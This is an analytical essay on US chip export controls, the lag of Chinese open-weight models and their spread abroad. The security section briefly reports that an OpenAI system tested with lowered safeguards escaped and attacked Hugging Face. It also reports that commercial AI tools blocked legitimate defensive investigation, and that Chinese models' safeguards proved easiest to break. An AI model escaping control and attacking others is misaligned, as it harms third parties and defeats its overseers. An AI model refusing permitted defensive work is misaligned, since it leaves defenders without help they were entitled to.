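So far DeepSeek has used Huawei's chips mostly to run and adjust models. In June 2026 a Huawei-led team said it had used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a model after the main training run and is a much smaller job. Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in general (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). In December DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash for customers on Ascend chips (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend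 chips*).

V4's main training run probably used Nvidia chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy, though it doesn't explain what the signs are. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer it quotes, thinks the training may have happened in data centres outside China.

China's effort also hasn't yet produced much output. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and it makes fewer of them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied chip performance by volume and estimated Huawei's total computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to improve greatly by 2030 but not to catch up, because the export controls restrict what it most needs to grow. So the controls may have made China try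 harder while also limiting its progress. Kuo is betting that the added effort will eventually outweigh the limits, and it may, but in 2026 the limits clearly had the larger effect.

### A lead in models or in computing power

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only a few months behind the best American ones, but China was far behind in computing power. People tend to think the controls failed if they judge them by the gap between models, and that they worked if they judge them by the gap in computing power.

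*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most direct measure of the gap in models. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched its score on a general index and the release of its weights. R1 was 130 days behind by this measure. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so it had reached 93 days by 3 December.

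Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks models can complete and reported the average gap on Epoch AI's general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model on cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached at least six months earlier.

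| Measure | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI's general index, average gap (Mozilla) | September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Length of task completed (Mozilla) | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These numbers count against one of Amodei's predictions. In January 2025 he said R1 was possible because reasoning models were at a "crossover point". Companies had only just begun to train them by reinforcement learning, so a little spending produced large gains and several companies could briefly keep up. He expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose. Nearly two years later Chinese companies were still keeping up, and on Raschka's measure their models were closer than R1 had been. Their models may have improved even more in usefulness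 than on that measure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do much of the programming that companies pay Anthropic for. They also warn against measuring models from different years on a single set of benchmarks, which is a reason to be cautious about the fall from 130 days.

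The computing gap is far wider. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The site had roughly 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

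The 10% figure for China leaves out much of the computing power its companies use, because they also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the *South China Morning Post*, put this remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Amodei may have been right that smugglers couldn't move millions of chips into China, but Chinese companies were on course to rent the equivalent of millions abroad. According to Technopolis News, the United States issued rules on 16 November 2026, after that forecast, to bar advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers.

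This is one reason why a short lag can't settle whether controls work. Kuo's forecast depends on China being able to do without restricted American chips, but if Chinese companies trained their best models on those chips, the lag shows only that the controls leaked. Also, nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be if China had been free to buy any chips it wanted. China's engineers are so strong that its models might not be behind at all.

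A three-month lag probably means a larger difference in ability now than it did when R1 came out, because models have improved faster since late 2024, according to Epoch AI. Raschka also compared only models that the public could use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Nor does the lag measure how many copies of its best model a country can run. Winter-Levy sees limiting that number as much of the point of the controls, since training one impressive model takes far less computing power than serving billions of people. If he is right, China could match every American release within weeks and still be behind in how widely it can run its models, which is what matters to the economy and the military.

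DeepSeek's next model, V5, may be a better test of the export controls than R1 was. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train it in 2027 mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). If V5 is trained only on Chinese chips and comes out a few months behind the frontier, Kuo's bet will look much better. If DeepSeek delays V5 or goes back to Nvidia, the controls will have done more than R1 led people to think.

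## Why Chinese companies release their models, and who uses them

Jeffrey Ding, Kuo's guest in March 2025, studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which can change almost every industry once firms everywhere learn to use them. If he is right about what makes countries powerful, it matters less how far Chinese models lag behind American ones.

### Ding's diffusion deficit

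Ding says a rising power has a "diffusion deficit" when it is good at inventing but poor at spreading its inventions. Such a country is less likely to keep rising than its inventions suggest, according to ChinaTalk's *Jeff Ding on US vs China AI*. He uses the Soviet Union as a cautionary example. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) quotes a 1969 CIA assessment that no major branch of Soviet industry used technology as advanced, on average, as its American or Western European counterpart. Ding thinks China has a similar weakness, and that analysts miss it because they look at patents, scientific papers and research spending.

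Kuo asked Ding whether open source might be closing the deficit, but only Sinica's subscribers can read his answer. Another podcast published an interview with Ding on the same day. In that interview, CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025), he judged the United States better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, because more American training institutions reach a decent standard. He thought China had put breakthroughs ahead of broad technical education. This is in tension with Kuo's Carnegie Mellon talk, which emphasized China's supply of science and engineering graduates. Ding still preferred "running fast" to restricting China's access to technology, because he thinks it is a better way for the United States to win. Kuo also opposes the controls, but because he thinks China will overcome them.

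When a model's weights are free, anyone can use it without paying or asking permission. Hospitals and factories still need engineers who can adapt it to their work, and Ding worries about a shortage of them in China. Firms in Iowa City can download a Chinese model as easily as firms in Chengdu. If Ding is right about training engineers, Chinese open models could do more to spread the use of AI in the United States than in China.

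Open-weight releases probably help inside China too. Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* describes firms that want to keep their data on their own systems, which open-weight models allow. The government's 2025 "AI+" policy also promotes adoption, calling for AI in every part of the economy. Kendra Schaefer sees this as a long-standing approach. In July 2025, on Trivium China's podcast, part of the Sinica network, she recalled a 2002 speech in which Zhu Rongji, then premier, welcomed the internet as a way to upgrade manufacturing.

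### What the register can show

Schaefer's study of China's register of generative AI tools, which she discussed on Sinica in June 2025, comes closer to measuring what Chinese firms were doing. Companies whose products could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, according to TechNode's *China approves 346 generative AI services under national registration scheme* (2025). A company files with its local internet regulator, which passes the application to the national one. The application must show how the company avoids 31 kinds of risk, from discrimination to "violating core socialist values", according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*.

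Schaefer combined two overlapping registers, one for synthetic media and a newer one for generative AI services. As of April 2025, she found 3,739 tools from roughly 2,000 companies, with another 250 to 300 added each month.

| Registered tools, April 2025 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| All tools | 3,739 |
| Offered to other developers, so more likely to be advanced | 1,104 |
| With "large model" in the record | 971 |
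| From state-affiliated organisations | About 834 |
| From Alibaba and its affiliates | 66 |
| From foreign multinationals | 19 |
| From DeepSeek | 3 |

About 22% of the tools came from state-affiliated organisations. Schaefer used a broad definition that included universities' companies and firms in which a state fund held a small stake, though she counted Huawei and ByteDance as private. Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu had nearly 80% of the registrations. State bodies mattered more in poorer regions such as Inner Mongolia, where they registered three of the five tools.

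More than half of the tools were general-purpose or made images, sound and video. There were 222 tools for education and 203 for health, but only 11 for agriculture and 7 for logistics. Schaefer had DeepSeek sort the tools by sector and checked a sample of 500, so these figures are approximate. She concluded that Chinese companies were still competing over the basic technology and hadn't yet moved far into particular industries, which is roughly what Ding would expect. She also thought DeepSeek was "more of an inevitability than an anomaly", given how many companies were trying.

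Schaefer guessed that most of the 971 "large models" were lightly adapted copies of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. If so, many companies were already building on freely available weights. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, another analysis of the register, found a pattern consistent with firms rushing to deploy DeepSeek.

The register doesn't show how widely each tool is used, since a tool with ten users and a tool with 100 million each get one entry. The rules apply to products for the public, so a steelmaker that runs a model only inside its own plant need not appear. The register therefore misses much of the diffusion that matters most to Ding.

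Later figures partly support Schaefer's forecast that competition would move to applications. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 new national filings in 2025 and 330 local registrations of applications that call a model already on file, compared with totals of 302 and 105 before 2025. The share of applications rose from about 26% to 43%, but national filings hadn't slowed down as she expected.

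### Why companies give models away

Not every Chinese company wanted to release its models. Robin Li, Baidu's founder, called open source an "IQ tax" and argued that customers who worked out the running costs would choose a closed model, according to ChinaTalk. Baidu later released its Ernie 4.5 models anyway, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

Schaefer argued on Trivium China's podcast that once DeepSeek had given away the best model in China, nobody had much reason to pay for the second best, so its competitors had to release theirs too. Baidu's reversal fits this explanation well. Alibaba had a further reason to release Qwen, because it makes money when customers buy cloud services and computing to use with the model.

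If open release is mainly a way for challengers to win users, companies that already have users should do less of it. ByteDance's Doubao app, for example, passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, and Hugging Face describes the company's open-source presence as relatively low-profile.

DeepSeek needs a separate explanation, since it began releasing its models before it faced this pressure. Kevin Xu told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek could share its work freely because it was under no commercial pressure. It had a hedge fund behind it and no plan for early profits, so it could act more like a research lab. This may well be true of DeepSeek, but it doesn't apply to Alibaba or Moonshot AI. The large sum DeepSeek raised in 2026 will test this explanation, because outside investors usually want a return. So far DeepSeek has kept publishing, including code it released in December for running a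 model on Huawei's chips.

Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China to open* (2026) attributes the open releases to a shortage of computing power. It argues that American chip controls left Chinese companies without enough hardware to serve the world, so they released their weights and let foreign cloud providers handle much of the computing. Microsoft, Google and Amazon started offering R1 soon after its release, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. But a company short of chips could also license its model to those providers for a fee, and ByteDance, which faces the same controls, keeps its main models closed. The shortage probably made open release more attractive without being the main reason for it.

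Others see a state strategy. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) writes that China has gone "all in" on open source, and that wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) lists five motives and advantages, including prestige, damage to American laboratories' revenue and state-backed capital. Cheap training and state money explain how a company can afford to give a model away, but they don't explain why it would want to.

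The order of events also suggests that the state was not the original cause of the releases. Interconnected's *Chinese Open Source* describes open source in China as a subculture among programmers that the leadership never treated as strategic until DeepSeek made it famous. The premier promised to support it in his annual address only after that. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) likewise dates a new phase of Chinese AI policy from DeepSeek's breakthrough. The government had long cared about AI, but MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* finds that its heaviest support goes to chips. State policy may help explain why companies kept releasing models after R1, but it does not explain the release of R1 well.

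How companies behave as their circumstances change should help separate these motives. If they mainly want users, they are likely to keep their best models closed once they have enough customers. If they release weights because they lack chips, they are likely to become less generous as their supply improves. If the state is behind the releases, they are likely to continue even when they hurt a company's business, and to stop when Beijing loses interest. The evidence is currently strongest for the commercial explanation, mainly because of Baidu and ByteDance.

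### Openness as diplomacy

By the summer of 2025 the Chinese government was using openness for diplomacy. Geopolitechs' *2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang described AI as a public good at the conference in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In Sinica Podcast's *The World AI Conference* (2025), Kuo said while introducing Triolo and Cunningham that he wanted to separate what was real in China's AI strategy from what was rhetorical.

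In the notes in Kuo's listing for that episode, about 17 of its 86 minutes are under AI safety and between six and seven are under diffusion. The notes do not record either guest's opinions or include a separate heading for openness.

Schaefer's opinion of the same conference is clearer because Trivium China published the full transcript. She found China's offer to share AI with poorer countries disingenuous and said China was leading but nobody was following. Later evidence only partly supports that judgement. The new organisation started in July 2026 with 29 founding members, according to Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), though the notes also mention "healthy skepticism about follow-through".

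### Who uses the models

Chinese open models have found users abroad. According to Luong, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Qwen by March 2026, the most for any model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. That is good evidence of interest among developers but weaker evidence of use, because one hobbyist can upload many variants that nobody runs. Once someone has downloaded a model, its maker usually can't see what they do with it. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) urged governments to find out in detail how people use the models before making policy about them.

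The best-known American users are start-ups and technology companies. According to the Sinica Podcast's notes, about 80% of the companies backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reportedly run on Chinese open models. The notes give no source, and such companies are hardly typical of American companies. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as users, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026). The chairs acknowledged that the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

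In July 2026, again on Trivium China's podcast, Schaefer said this had more to do with supply and demand than with rivalry. Many companies want a cheap, adequate model that they control, and she saw few competitive American ones. Her own firm, which processes documents in bulk, doesn't care whether its model is Chinese. She expected demand to last longest in developing countries, where start-ups and public bodies have less money. Soon after R1's release, the technology analyst John Lee had similarly explained on China Global South Project, another podcast in the Sinica network, why he thought DeepSeek would do well in poorer countries.

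American policy has changed in response. The government's AI plan of July 2025 treated open models as a strategic asset, and a month later OpenAI released open-weight models for the first time in almost six years, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. When R1 came out, Andrew Ng had warned in *Three takeaways from DeepSeek's big week* that if the United States stifled open models, many businesses would end up using ones that reflected China's values.

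### The security objection

The case against Chinese open models gets stronger as the models improve. Schaefer pointed out on Trivium China's podcast that a company can withdraw a closed model the same day it discovers a serious flaw, but nobody can recall weights that are already on the internet. Chinese models also seem easier to misuse. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites two evaluators, one based in China, who both found OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards the hardest to break and those of Chinese models the easiest. A Chinese company could therefore publish a model that helps someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen. This is a practical worry because open models are only about half a year behind closed ones in cybersecurity.

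The House chairs also worried about dependence, warning that American companies would need years to remove Chinese models later. They recommended keeping these models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure.

In July 2026, an OpenAI system being tested with lowered safeguards escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial AI tools, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work, so the company used Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.2 instead. Schaefer found the incident frightening, but also thought it was a good argument for letting companies control their own tools.

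The Cognitive Revolution notes that most of the national gap in safeguards disappears if OpenAI and Anthropic are left out of the comparison. Users who run a model on their own machines don't have to send their data to China, and they may avoid some censorship. Schaefer thought in 2025 that DeepSeek filtered answers on its own service, and that downloaded copies lacked the filter but still repeated party positions learned in training.

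These are good arguments against singling out Chinese models, but they don't remove the danger of releasing a model that nobody can recall. That danger would apply equally to the American open models that the House chairs want to encourage.

### Limits from both governments

Beijing has begun to worry about the same thing. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending model weights abroad. Schaefer told Trivium China's listeners that officials had to balance the companies' competitiveness, the security risks and their own control over Chinese technology. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, one contributor couldn't tell whether the talk of restrictions came from concern about safety or from fear of losing know-how.

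Xi Jinping endorsed open source at that year's Shanghai conference. Schaefer pointed out that Xi had put it first among his principles and concluded that China wouldn't retreat from it. Kuo was less impressed, noting that Xi had given open source only one line and citing Matt Sheehan's view that the endorsement only restated existing policy. Kuo's reading seems safer, since Xi also promised tighter control of AI in the speech.

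Schaefer guessed that Beijing would let foreigners use new models online at once but delay releasing the weights until they had passed a review. She thought this could go badly, because the ministry is slow to approve exports and has no expertise in AI safety. Officials might also approve nothing for fear of blame, as had happened with data exports.

The ministry published draft controls on 16 October. They cover 23 AI technologies and would restrict deploying certain models overseas but not access through websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register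 exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The draft is close to Schaefer's guess, though less strict on open source than she had feared. The exemption covers models that are already public. A new model isn't public until its maker releases it, so its weights might still need a licence, and much will depend on how quickly officials grant one.

In July, Washington was also reported to be considering blacklisting companies, an executive order and rules on supply-chain security, but the Sinica Podcast's notes conclude that none really fits the problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. Schaefer compared the situation with the 2024 American ban on the Russian security company Kaspersky, which worked because no other Russian software was popular enough to replace it. China has many AI companies, so banning one would leave plenty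 of others.

She also suggested that delays might soon matter less than people assumed, because most businesses don't need the best model available. Within a year or two, they may pick one that works and keep it for several years. If they do, a six-month wait for new weights would do Chinese companies little harm.
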